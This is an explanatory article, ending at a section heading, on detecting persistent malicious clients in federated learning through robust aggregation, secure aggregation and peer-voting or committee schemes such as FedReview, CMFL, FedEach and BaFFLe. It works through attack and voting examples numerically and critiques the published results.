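# Peer voting and graph neural networks for finding persistent attackers in distributed training

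## What can a malicious participant do, and why identify it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. A server sends the current model to clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the resulting change, called an update. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phone keyboards and photo collections in mind. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists deployments in Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit scoring at the Chinese bank WeBank.

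The server doesn't control the training on each client, so a client can send back anything. A persistent attacker keeps one identity and sends harmful updates in many of the rounds it joins. One family of defences lets other clients test and vote on each client's work. Another treats the clients as nodes in a graph and runs a graph neural network, which computes a representation of each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. Both can be used to identify the attackers, which most defences don't attempt.

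### One round of training

At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ trains for a few passes over its $n_k$ local examples, arrives at new parameters $w_{t+1}^k$, and returns the update $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

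Here $n$ is the total number of examples held by the selected clients. This rule is called federated averaging, or FedAvg. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 federated learning platforms and simulators. All 14 offer FedAvg, but only three list an aggregation rule designed to resist attackers.

Cross-device learning has thousands to billions of clients, mostly phones, and the server selects a tiny fraction of them each round. Cross-silo learning has up to about a hundred organisations, such as hospitals, and all of them take part in every round. This makes it much easier to build up a record on a hospital than on a phone that rarely joins.

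Clients' data usually follow different distributions, a condition called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). A children's hospital and a geriatric clinic hold different X-rays, so their honest updates pull the model in different directions, which makes malicious updates harder to spot. Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector, a defence that predicts each client's next update from past ones and flags clients that keep deviating. With slight noise added to the features or labels, it made no errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two simple image datasets. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided by writer, it missed every attacker.

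### Poisoning, scaling and backdoors

An attacker may try to make the model worse at everything, which is called untargeted poisoning. It may instead plant a backdoor, which makes the model err on inputs the attacker chose and act normally on the rest. It can do either by corrupting its own training data, for instance by swapping labels, or by tampering with the update directly. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, describes sign flipping as one of the simplest forms of tampering. The attacker computes an honest gradient and multiplies it by $-\lambda$ before sending it.

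Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data. Eight honest ones all send the same update $g$, and two attackers send $-\lambda g$. The average is

$$\frac{8g - 2\lambda g}{10} = (0.8 - 0.2\lambda)\,g$$

At $\lambda = 1$, training slows to 60% of a full step. At $\lambda = 4$, the average is zero and the model stops learning. At $\lambda = 5$, the average is $-0.2g$, so each step moves the model in the wrong direction. In *FedReview*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) call this the scaling attack and by default set $\lambda$ to the ratio of honest to malicious clients, which here is 4, the value at which learning stops.

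Real updates differ from client to client, so the threshold is less exact in practice. On Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records, Zheng and colleagues found that $\lambda$ had to exceed 2 to do real harm. The well-known min-max attack, which keeps its updates close to the honest ones to escape notice, had a $\lambda$ between −1 and 2 on the same data and did little damage even with no defence in place.

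Scaling can also plant a backdoor. An attacker among the ten clients trains a model $X$ that performs the normal task well and contains the backdoor, then sends $10(X - w_t)$. Averaging divides by ten, so the full difference $X - w_t$ enters the shared model. Late in training the honest updates are small and partly cancel, which leaves the result close to $X$. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues named this technique "model replacement" in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). In their experiments, one attacker selected in one round was enough for 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised participants achieved 50% backdoor accuracy, while an attacker who only poisoned data needed 400 to do the same.

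### What robust aggregation leaves undone

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule whose result a few extreme values cannot change much. The median takes the middle value for each parameter separately, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum, as *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) describes it, keeps the one update closest to its nearest neighbours. In the ten-client example the median is $g$ whatever $\lambda$ the attackers choose, so the attack fails. But the rule does not identify the attackers, so the same two clients stay enrolled, the server may select them again next round, and they can try a subtler attack. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason such defences cannot fully contain an attack. Subtler attacks can succeed. When 20% of clients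 used an attack tailored to the trimmed mean, Khan and colleagues measured an accuracy loss below 1% on MNIST and of up to 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

The timing of attacks gives another reason to remove attackers. In *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025) made a quarter of the clients malicious and varied when they attacked. Label flipping in the middle 30% of rounds had little effect on final accuracy because the models recovered. The same attack did more harm when it ran throughout training or in the last 30% of rounds. The main concern is therefore an attacker who is still enrolled at the end, though this evidence comes from ten-round runs on MNIST alone.

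### What secure aggregation hides

To find an attacker, a server would naturally start by looking at single updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that prevents this by showing the server only the sum. In the basic scheme of Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Client A sends $a + r$, client B sends $b - r$, and the server can recover $a + b$ but neither part. (The full protocol adds further steps to cope with clients that drop out.)

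Secure aggregation hides individual updates because they can expose private data. In a keyboard model, for example, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal which words a person typed. With secure aggregation, the server learns only that at least one client typed a word. The summed update can still expose an element to which very few clients contributed, a problem that *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) addresses.

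Secure aggregation also hides attackers. In the ten-client example with $\lambda = 5$, the server receives the sum $-2g$. It may notice that the model has become worse, but it cannot tell from the sum which clients were responsible. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed this out in 2018, and *CQSA* (2026) still lists it as a limit on detecting misbehaviour. However, Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they examined do not use secure aggregation.

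### Rejecting a model, discarding an update, excluding a client

Authors often use "detection" for three different goals. They need different evidence, and their mistakes have different costs.

The server can reject a bad model by discarding the merged result of a round and going back to the previous model. This can work under secure aggregation because the server only has to detect that the merged result is bad. However, it also discards the honest clients' work from that round.

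Discarding a bad update removes one client's contribution from one round. This normally requires access to individual updates, and a mistake removes one honest contribution.

Of these measures, only identifying and excluding a client stops an attacker from coming back. This requires evidence that a particular client caused the harm. Excluding an honest client by mistake means losing all its future contributions, and on non-IID data that client may be the only source of some rare kind of example.

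The labels on published methods don't reliably show which goal the methods serve. Dou and colleagues describe their method as identifying malicious clients, but their server only ignores a flagged client's model for that round. They reason that attackers may attack only in some rounds, and that permanent removal could shut out honest clients. FLDetector's server instead stops training, removes the flagged clients and starts again.

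### The usual assumptions

Most defences assume an honest majority, but an honest majority among all clients does not guarantee one in every round. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten at random each round, attackers make up at least half the draw in about 2.5% of rounds, or roughly five in 200.

Methods that rely on history also need stable identities. Zheng and colleagues let clients leave and rejoin under new identification numbers, so their defence cannot use a client's past. One attacker may also run many identities at once, known as Sybil identities. Many experiments fix the set of attackers at the start. Kritharakis and colleagues allow it to change from round to round, which is closer to what happens when malware spreads between devices. A long clean record is then weak evidence that a device is still honest, because it may have been infected recently.

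Finally, these defences rely on an honest server. For secure aggregation, Bonawitz and colleagues instead assume that clients follow the protocol and that the server may try to learn more than it should. These opposing assumptions cause much of the difficulty in combining the defences with secure aggregation.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. An attacker with partial knowledge has only the data and models of the clients it controls. One with full knowledge, which Dou and colleagues test against, also has every honest client's model and the server's aggregation rule. Sign flipping requires neither the honest clients' models nor the aggregation rule, but the scaling attack as Zheng and colleagues define it uses the average of the selected clients' updates. They argue that an attacker could read these updates if traffic were unencrypted or all clients shared one encryption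 key. Chen and colleagues consider such access impractical because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the upload deadline.

### How realistic are the attacks?

Researchers have already questioned the experimental settings. Wainakh, Zimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Learning Attacks Revisited*, reviewed 48 attack papers and found at least one questionable assumption or evaluation fallacy in each. Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 defence papers and found that about 40% used simplistic attacks and only 24% tested the cross-device setting.

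Chen and colleagues object most to how many attackers studies assume and how often those attackers take part. Studies commonly make 20% to 50% of clients malicious and guarantee them a place in each round. If ten of 100 clients are drawn at random, an attacker must control about 70 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four places (71 by the paper's approximation, 69 by exact calculation). Chen and colleagues argue that studies should make 1% to 10% of clients malicious. They also calculate that a given client has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being drawn in five consecutive rounds. That counts against attacks that need consecutive rounds, but much less against a patient attacker, who can still expect to be drawn about 50 times in 500 rounds.

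Backdoor attacks gave erratic results when rerun with random selection, few attackers, and uneven data and devices. On Purchase-100, one attack succeeded at only one proportion of attackers, and normal accuracy collapsed there too, which would have exposed the attack. Several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. The server in these tests had no defence, and the paper omits its results for untargeted attacks.

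Khan and colleagues tested an untargeted attack on data from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, with about 300,000 clients. At that scale, the customary 20% of attackers would mean 60,000 hijacked devices. With fewer than 5% attackers, the attack had no effect even on the plain average. However, they note that earlier work on three other datasets measured some damage with as few as 0.01% of clients malicious. I would not apply either result to a consortium of ten banks, where one dishonest member is already 10% of the clients and takes part in every round.

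### Counting errors

The true positive rate is the share of malicious items that a defence flags. The false positive rate is the share of honest items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. An "item" can be an update, a merged model or a client, and the choice changes these numbers a great deal.

Suppose 10 of 100 clients always attack, and each round selects ten clients at random. Then 10% of clients and, on average, 10% of updates are malicious, but about 67% of merged models contain at least one malicious update. Each study has to specify whether it counts all of those as bad models or only the ones that perform worse.

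Precision also depends on how common attackers are. A defence might flag 90% of attackers and 10% of honest clients. If 30 of 100 clients are attackers, it accuses 27 attackers and 7 honest clients, for a precision of 79%. With the same rates but only 10 attackers, it accuses 9 attackers and 9 honest clients, and precision falls to 50%. A test with many attackers therefore makes the defence's accusations look more reliable than they would be in a realistic deployment, where attackers are rarer.

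Errors also add up over time. If a defence wrongly flags 5% of honest updates, independently each time, and expels clients at the first flag, an honest client that takes part in 50 rounds has a 92% chance of being expelled.

Dou and colleagues also report overall accuracy and the false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate. The false positive and false negative columns in their table appear to be swapped. In one test with 30% attackers, they give FLDetector a false positive rate of 1.00, a false negative rate of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0.70. Those error rates would mean that FLDetector flagged every client, which would give an accuracy of 0.30, whereas flagging nobody would give 0.70. Several other rows are also consistent only if the columns are swapped.

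## How do clients vote on each other's updates?

The most direct way to check an update is to apply it to the model and test the result on labelled examples. A federated server usually has none, but the clients do. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019) was an early proposal to have clients do the testing. The server sends models to selected clients, who measure accuracy on their own data and report back. The server then adjusts the weight of each update based on these reports. FedReview, by Zheng and colleagues, turns such reports into votes and discards the updates that do worst.

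### FedReview, step by step

A round starts as usual. A random set of clients trains, and each client $c$ in the set returns an update $\Delta_c$. The server then randomly picks reviewers from the clients that are not training in this round and sends each reviewer all the updates. No client therefore reviews its own update, but a malicious reviewer may receive an accomplice's.

Reviewer $r$ adds each update to the current model and computes the loss $\ell_{c,r}$ of the resulting model on its own training data. The loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the true labels, so a high loss suggests a bad update. To decide how many losses are suspiciously high, the reviewer takes their median $\mu_r$ and a typical distance from it:

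$$\sigma_r = \sqrt{\operatorname{median}_c\,(\ell_{c,r}-\mu_r)^2}$$

The reviewer then counts the updates with $\ell_{c,r} > \mu_r + k\sigma_r$, where $k$ is 1 by default. It doesn't use the more familiar mean and standard deviation because a few huge losses would inflate both, raising the threshold and making the reviewer count too few outliers.

The reviewer also ranks the updates from highest loss to lowest, and sends the count and the ranking to the server. The server takes the median $\hat n$ of all the counts. Each reviewer then casts one vote against each of the top $\hat n$ updates in its ranking. The server discards the $\hat n$ updates with the most votes and averages the rest.

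Suppose five clients send updates A to E, and E is poisoned. Reviewers 1 and 2 are honest and measure these losses:

| | A | B | C | D | E | Median | $\sigma_r$ | Threshold | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 2.40 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 1.90 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 2 |

Reviewer 2 counts one update too many, because C is honest but happens to fit this reviewer's data badly. Reviewer 3 works for the attacker. It ranks A worst, B second worst and E best, and reports a count of 0. The counts are 1, 2 and 0, so $\hat n = 1$. Reviewers 1 and 2 vote against E, reviewer 3 votes against A, and the server discards E.

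Reviewer 3 can do more damage by reporting a count of 5, which makes the median count 2. Reviewer 1 then votes against E and D, reviewer 2 against E and C, and reviewer 3 against A and B. The server still discards E, which has two votes against it, but it must also discard one of the four honest updates, which are tied on one vote each. If two of the three reviewers lied, the server would keep E and discard A. Zheng and colleagues call the procedure a majority vote, although the server can discard an update without a majority against it.

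The default $k=1$ is strict. By the definition of $\sigma_r$, half of the losses lie within one $\sigma_r$ of the median. If the losses spread evenly to both sides, about a quarter lie above the threshold, whether or not anyone is attacking. In a round with ten updates, that means two or three rejections, which happens to be about the right number when 20% of clients are malicious.

### How well FedReview worked

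Zheng and colleagues used that proportion of attackers. They simulated 100 clients on Purchase-100, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST (handwritten characters), and 3,597 on FEMNIST. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked 10 clients to train (30 on FEMNIST) and the same number to review. Malicious clients used the scaling attack with $\lambda = 5$. Those picked as reviewers submitted a false ranking that put the poisoned updates below the honest ones.

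The table gives the final model's accuracy in per cent, first under attack and then with no attackers. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several selected updates instead of keeping one.

| | Purchase-100 | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.4 / 85.5 | 2.1 / 81.1 | 10.0 / 87.8 | 3.4 / 62.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 14.3 / 81.7 | 2.2 / 79.5 | 10.0 / 85.9 | 38.8 / 55.0 |
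| Median | 37.6 / 85.3 | 30.2 / 78.3 | 10.1 / 85.6 | 49.1 / 62.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 52.1 / 84.7 | 48.3 / 79.4 | 11.3 / 87.7 | 23.2 / 61.2 |
| FedReview | 83.0 / 85.7 | 78.7 / 80.5 | 84.6 / 87.8 | 56.5 / 62.6 |

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the three robust rules barely beat guessing, while FedReview scored about three points lower than in a clean run. Its rejections of honest updates also don't seem to lower its accuracy when there is no attack. FedReview's lead is smallest on FEMNIST, at about seven points over the median. ARFED, a more recent defence that removes outlying updates, came closer still, with 51.4%. FEMNIST also has by far the most clients, and its data is divided by writer, which makes it the closest of the four datasets to a real deployment.

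The results depend heavily on the share of attackers. With 30% malicious clients, accuracy under FedReview fell to 43.3% on Purchase-100 and to 2.1% on EMNIST, which is no better than random guessing. Lowering $k$ to 0.5, so that reviewers reject more updates, raised accuracy to 75.4% and 68.6%, respectively. With 40% malicious clients, neither setting worked on either dataset. The server therefore has to guess the approximate share of attackers before choosing $k$.

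Uneven data also cause trouble, since reviewers judge every update on their own examples. Zheng and colleagues gave each client a random mix of classes. On EMNIST, FedReview did no better than guessing even when the mixes were only moderately uneven. To fix this, they had reviewers resample their data so that each class they hold counts equally, and raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.015. With moderately uneven mixes, accuracy rose to 72.9%, compared with 74.8% for a clean run. With very uneven mixes, it reached 60.2%, compared with 72.2%. Because they made both changes at once, it's unclear how much of the recovery comes from the better reviews.

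They also tried an attacker who knows the defence and uses some of the clients under its control as stand-in reviewers, searching for the largest reversed update that they would accept. Some of these updates got past the real reviewers, but $\lambda$ stayed below 2, too small to do much harm. This is because an update must give a low loss on clients' data to pass, while an attacker who wants to ruin the model needs a high loss. The same reasoning does not apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model performs normally on ordinary examples and an honest reviewer would see nothing wrong with its loss. Zheng and colleagues considered only untargeted attacks.

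### Who gets to vote

FedReview draws reviewers at random, so attackers become reviewers in proportion to their numbers. Committee schemes are meant to improve on this by using one round's scores to choose the next round's voters. *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the server with a committee and a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant can rewrite. Instead of training, committee members test each update on their own data and report the accuracy, and the median of their reports becomes the update's score. Only updates that qualify enter the record and the merged model. In the variant meant to resist attacks, the clients with the highest scores form the next committee.

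The argument for this election is inductive. If more than half of the first committee is honest, poisoned updates get low median scores. Their senders then win no seats, so the second committee is honest as well, and so on. But this only works against attackers who misbehave from the start. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a client can train honestly until it has a seat and then begin to lie.

Che, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Decentralized Federated Learning Framework via Committee Mechanism with Convergence Guarantee*, elect the next committee from the middle of the ranking instead. In their scheme, CMFL, members give high scores to updates that resemble their own. If the top scorers took over, each committee would resemble the one before, and the first committee would permanently set the direction of training. Attackers should rank at the bottom, so choosing from the middle is still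 fairly safe. The old members step down and wait to be elected again.

The evidence for both schemes comes from mild attacks. Li and colleagues simulated 900 devices on FEMNIST. Without attackers, their committee method scored 0.2 to 0.7 points lower in accuracy than ordinary federated learning. It withstood a higher share of malicious devices than the plain average or the median, even though malicious committee members gave poisoned updates scores of 90% to 100%. But the poison was random noise, which is among the easier kinds to detect.

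Che and colleagues tested CMFL with 10% malicious clients on FEMNIST, tweets and lines from Shakespeare. The three attacks reversed the direction of the update, replaced the update with zeros, or only shrank it by up to half. CMFL reached higher accuracy than the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum. It accepted only the best-scoring 40% of updates in each round. In a run without attackers, this made it slower and less accurate than ordinary federated learning, and many clients never had an update accepted.

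A panel can also be very small. *FedEach* (Lim, Tanjung and colleagues, 2025) divides clients into evaluators and participants, whose models need the evaluators' approval. In the first round, every client tests every other client's model, and the clients with the best results become evaluators. From then on, the evaluators test each participant's model on their own data and report an F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1. A participant passes if its average score exceeds a fixed threshold $\delta$. The server merges the passing models with the evaluators' own models, which nobody tests. The clients whose models are most similar to the merged one become the next evaluators.

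Lim and colleagues used two evaluators and three datasets in which wearable sensors or phones record people walking, sitting or climbing stairs. Each volunteer was one client, and half of the clients took part in each round as participants. Malicious clients added random noise to their training data. The figures are accuracies in per cent after runs of 50 rounds, averaged over five repetitions:

| Dataset | Malicious clients | Plain average | FedEach |
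|---|---|---|---|
| UCI-HAR | 20% | 87.5 | 89.9 |
| UCI-HAR | 70% | 55.7 | 88.1 |
| USC-HAD | 20% | 59.3 | 67.0 |
| USC-HAD | 70% | 39.7 | 63.1 |
| WISDM | 20% | 63.4 | 75.9 |
| WISDM | 70% | 47.9 | 76.0 |

FedEach probably withstands a malicious majority because these clients only train badly. Lim and colleagues describe no false scoring, so a malicious client that became an evaluator would presumably still report what it measured. The results show that FedEach can cope with many clients whose data are poor, but not that it can cope with a majority that reports false scores. Lim and colleagues also left out the proportions of malicious clients between 20% and 70%, where they say performance was unstable, and tested no attacker who adapts to the defence.

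Another method, which estimates each client's marginal effect on accuracy, did slightly better than FedEach on UCI-HAR and USC-HAD but took about twelve times as long in a timing test.

At the other extreme, *BlockFLow* (Mugunthan, Rahman and Kagal, 2020) has each participant use its own data to score every other participant's model. Participants first submit their scores in encrypted form and reveal them only after a deadline, so that nobody can copy another participant's scores. Since voters are not drawn at random, attackers cannot gain from a lucky draw. They could still gain by enrolling many times, so BlockFLow admits only accounts approved in advance.

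### What a voter examines

In most of these schemes, a voter runs other clients' models on its own data. The voter must therefore see individual updates, which secure aggregation would hide. Sharing these updates may also expose the sender's data to other clients as well as to the server. Voters don't need individual updates if they vote on the merged model instead. Mugunthan and colleagues have each participant add random noise to its model before sharing it, which limits what others can learn about any single record.

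CMFL's committee members do not run the models at all. Member $c$ trains on its own data, obtains a gradient $g_c$, and scores client $k$ by how close the two gradients are:

$$P_k^c = \frac{1}{\lVert g_k - g_c\rVert^2}$$

Each voter compares a peer's update with its own, so the voter's data still affect the score indirectly. A client with unusual data gets low scores from voters with typical data, even if it is honest.

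*PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) compares updates in more detail. Four to six assigned peers judge each update against the other updates they hold. They compare the size of the change in each layer of the network with the median. In the test network, which has four sets of weights, a peer votes to reject an update if at least two sets changed by more than 2.5 times or less than a tenth of the median amount. It also votes to reject if the update points clearly against the median direction. Each voter publishes the numbers behind its vote. Anyone can recompute the size check from the public record, which makes some lies provable.

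The experiment spread images of colon tissue unevenly among 20 participants, four of them malicious. The voters excluded 93% of updates with added noise and 91% of sign-flipped ones, but did very badly against attacks designed to look normal. They excluded 5% of min-max updates and none from "a little is enough", which shifts the honest average by an amount small enough to stay within the usual range. Updates from that second attack looked more typical than honest ones, with an average cosine similarity to the median direction of 0.69, compared with 0.23 for honest updates. They also did little harm. With no defence, accuracy was 77.0% under this attack and 77.6% without an attack.

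Testing updates on real data isn't always better. Abed and colleagues also tested VBFL, an older scheme in which validators briefly retrain each model on their own data, then vote based on the change in accuracy. When all participants had similar data, VBFL caught none of the noisy updates because the retraining repaired the damage before the vote.

A third option is to use a public dataset. In *FIDELIS* (Carney, Dagher and colleagues, 2025), the clients first agree on a judge model. Each client trains a network on the public data several times and records how its gradients behave, summarising each run in 45 numbers. From these it builds a candidate judge called an isolation forest, which detects anomalies by splitting data at random and noting which points separate quickly from the rest. All clients then test every candidate on a clean part of the public data and cast encrypted votes to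 pass or fail each one. The candidate with the most passes serves as the judge for the whole of training. In each round, every client runs every update through this judge and votes for or against the update. An update needs more than half of the votes to enter the average.

FedReview's reviewers may honestly disagree because they have different data, whereas honest clients in FIDELIS apply the same judge and the same public data to the same updates, so they should all get nearly the same answer. The vote in FIDELIS protects against clients who misreport the judge's verdict, but it can't correct the judge. The election only requires candidates to recognise clean data as clean, so a judge that never flags anything would get a perfect score.

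Carney and colleagues tested the scheme with 50, 100 and 150 clients that trained an image classifier, pretrained on other pictures, to tell cats from dogs. Each client had 800 images, and malicious clients relabelled dogs as cats in 35% of their data. When a quarter of the clients were malicious, the judge caught about 95% to 100% of poisoned updates from the sixth epoch on. Its F1 score, which also reflects false alarms, was mostly between 70% and 75%. These figures imply that only 55% to 60% of the flagged updates were malicious, and that the judge flagged more than a fifth of the honest ones.

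The merged model stayed above 98% accuracy with up to 35% malicious clients. This is limited evidence that the defence works, because only about 12% of all training labels were wrong at that level, the task is easy for a pretrained network, and the paper reports no result without the defence for comparison.

### Binary votes, scores and rankings

The schemes also differ in what a voter submits and how the ballots turn into a decision.

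| Scheme | Voters | Basis of the vote | Ballot and rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedReview (Zheng and colleagues) | Random clients not in training | Loss on own data | Ranking and count; most votes against | Drops the update |
| Blockchain committee (Li and colleagues) | Elected committee | Accuracy on own data | Score; median | Drops the update; managers keep a blacklist |
| CMFL (Che and colleagues) | Elected committee | Distance from own gradient | Score; inverse of the mean squared distance, fixed quota | Drops the update |
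| BlockFLow (Mugunthan and colleagues) | Everyone | Accuracy or F1 on own data | Score; median, with a penalty for outlying voters | Lowers the weight and payment of a named account |
| FIDELIS (Carney and colleagues) | Everyone | Shared judge and public data | Binary; more than half | Drops the update |
| FedEach (Lim and colleagues) | Evaluators (two in the tests) | F1 on own data | Score; mean against a threshold | Drops the model and marks the client |
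| PoCQ (Abed and colleagues) | Four to six assigned peers | Size and direction of the update | Binary; more than half, weighted by reputation | Drops the update; can suspend the client |

Binary voting limits how much one dishonest client can affect the result, since its most extreme vote is still a single yes or no. However, a barely suspicious update counts the same as an extremely harmful one, and somebody has to choose the cut-off in advance.

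Scores carry more information, but they depend on the voter's data. Suppose a hospital with blurred scans gives a good update 0.55 and a bad one 0.30, while a hospital with sharp scans gives them 0.90 and 0.60. The second hospital scores the bad update higher than the first scores the good one. This makes a fixed threshold such as FedEach's $\delta$ hard to set. Lim and colleagues chose it by hand, using 0.7 for one dataset and 0.5 for the other two. On USC-HAD, when the noise was low, a higher threshold reduced accuracy because the extra data admitted by a lower threshold helped more than stricter selection.

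Rankings avoid the problem of scale because both hospitals in the example put the good update first. But some update always ranks last, even when every update is honest, so a ranking cannot show how many to reject. This is why FedReview needs the reviewers' counts. CMFL converts its scores into a ranking and applies a fixed quota, so it rejects the same share of updates whether there are many attackers or none.

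The rule for combining scores matters at least as much as the type of ballot. FedEach takes the mean, so when there are two evaluators, one liar can overturn a result. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. If the honest evaluator gives a good model 0.8 and the liar gives it 0, the average is 0.4 and the model fails. If the honest evaluator gives a bad model 0.2 and the liar gives it 1.0, the average is 0.6 and the model passes.

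CMFL's rule has a subtler weakness. The final score is the inverse of the average squared distance over the $C$ committee members:

$$P_k = \frac{C}{\sum_{c} 1/P_k^c}$$

Suppose four of five committee members find a squared distance of 1 between their own gradients and an honest client's, and the fifth falsely reports a score corresponding to a squared distance of 1,000. The client's final score drops from 1 to about 0.005. A poisoned update at a true squared distance of 10 from every member's gradient would score 0.1 and rank above the honest one. One member can therefore push any client's score close to zero, although it can do little to raise an accomplice's. CMFL requires more than half of the committee to agree on the list of accepted updates, but every member computes that list from the same scores, including the false one. The median used by Li and colleagues would have stayed at 1.

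BlockFLow uses the median too, and adds a penalty for voters who stray from it. If a participant's score for some model differs from the median by $t$, its rating as an evaluator is

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{0.5 - t}{0.5 + t}\right)$$

A difference of 0.1 gives a rating of 0.67, and a difference of 0.5 or more gives zero. BlockFLow counts only each participant's worst rating. It rescales so that the best participant has 1, then takes the lower of this rating and the median score of the participant's own model. The result determines the weight of the participant's model in the average and how much of the deposit the participant gets back.

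Mugunthan and colleagues tested this with 50 participants and simple models on two tabular datasets. When a minority of participants gave each other perfect scores, their models' median scores rose slightly, but the penalty pushed their overall scores below those of honest participants. Participants who trained on random data or inverted labels also got lower overall scores. These attack tests measured only the scores, so they don't show how accurate the shared model would have been.

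The penalty also rewards participants for agreeing with each other, whether or not their votes are accurate. In most of the tests, participants held equal shares of one dataset, so honest ones had little reason to disagree. A hospital with unusual patients might correctly find that a popular model works badly for them, and it would lose money for reporting this.

### Dropping an update or naming a client

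Most schemes in the table don't keep a list of suspects, though all of them could, because whoever runs the vote generally knows whose update lost. FedReview keeps no history, so a client whose update fails is as likely as any other to be selected again. FIDELIS and CMFL also act only against individual updates, not the clients who sent them. In the blockchain committee scheme, the managers refuse entry to devices that the community has expelled for misconduct, but Li and colleagues do not specify how many bad scores amount to misconduct.

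In FedEach, each failed evaluation adds a zero to the client's record, which lowers its chance of selection. Lim and colleagues suggest that five zeros in a row could end its participation. BlockFLow attaches its scores to named accounts but uses them to set weights and payments. It expels participants only for procedural failures such as missing a deadline.

A rejection is weaker evidence against a client when the voting scheme rejects updates more readily. Under FedReview's default setting, reviewers may reject about a quarter of updates in a round with no attackers, so a single rejection is weak evidence of malice, even when the reviewers are unanimous.

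## How can clients vote when single updates are hidden?

Under secure aggregation, clients can still vote on whether the merged model is bad, but if it is, any contributor could be responsible. To identify an attacker, the server must either learn something about smaller groups of clients, which reduces privacy, or rely on extra reports or cryptography, which require new assumptions.

### A vote on the merged model

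*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses a vote of this sort to catch backdoors. After merging the updates, the server picks $n$ clients at random as validators. It sends them the new model and a history of recent models that passed earlier votes, which adds traffic. Each validator runs all these models on its own labelled data and votes for or against the new one. If the votes against it reach the quorum $q$, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one.

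Validators don't know which inputs trigger the backdoor, so they look for side effects. For each class, a validator uses its own examples to measure how often the model misclassifies examples from that class and how often it wrongly puts other examples in that class. The validator then calculates how much each error rate changed from one model to the next. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per step. In normal training the changes are similar from round to round, but a newly planted backdoor tends to shift the errors of one or a few classes.

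The validator treats the 20 numbers as one point and computes the point's local outlier factor, which compares how isolated the point is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. A factor well above 1 suggests an outlier. The validator votes against the new model if the model's factor exceeds the average for the latest accepted models.

### Choosing the quorum

Malicious validators may vote against clean models and for poisoned ones. Honest validators also make mistakes, for instance when they hold few examples of the affected class. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ validators are malicious, and a share $\rho$ of the honest ones judge correctly.

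A clean model should survive even if all $m$ malicious validators and the $(1-\rho)(n-m)$ mistaken honest ones vote against it, so $q$ must be larger than their sum. A poisoned model should fall when only the $\rho(n-m)$ correct honest validators vote against it, so $q$ can't be larger than that. Together:

$$m + (1-\rho)(n-m) < q \le \rho(n-m)$$

The left side equals $n - \rho(n-m)$. It is smaller than the right side only if $\rho(n-m) > n/2$, so no quorum works unless more than half of all validators are honest and judge correctly.

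With $n = 10$, $m = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the condition becomes $2.8 < q \le 7.2$, which allows any quorum from 3 to 7. With $\rho = 0.6$, it becomes $5.2 < q \le 4.8$, which no quorum satisfies.

These bounds treat an average as if it held in every round. Suppose instead that each of the eight honest validators errs independently 10% of the time, and the two malicious ones always vote the wrong way:

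| Quorum | Clean models rejected | Poisoned models accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | below 0.01% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 7 | 0.04% | 19% |

A quorum of 3 satisfies the inequality but is a poor choice, because a mistake by one honest validator lets the two malicious validators block a clean model. It is also optimistic to assume that validators make errors independently, since a backdoor that leaves no trace in one validator's data may well leave none in the others'.

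Andreina and colleagues introduce $\rho$ as the share of honest validators who err, but their quorum formula only makes sense if $\rho$ is the share who judge correctly, as above. Later they use $\rho$ for the error share again and calculate that if half the honest validators are wrong, a panel of ten can tolerate three malicious members. By the inequality, no quorum would work in that case, even with no malicious validators. Their figure is right only if honest validators miss poisoned models half the time but never vote against a clean one.

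### How well BAFFLE worked

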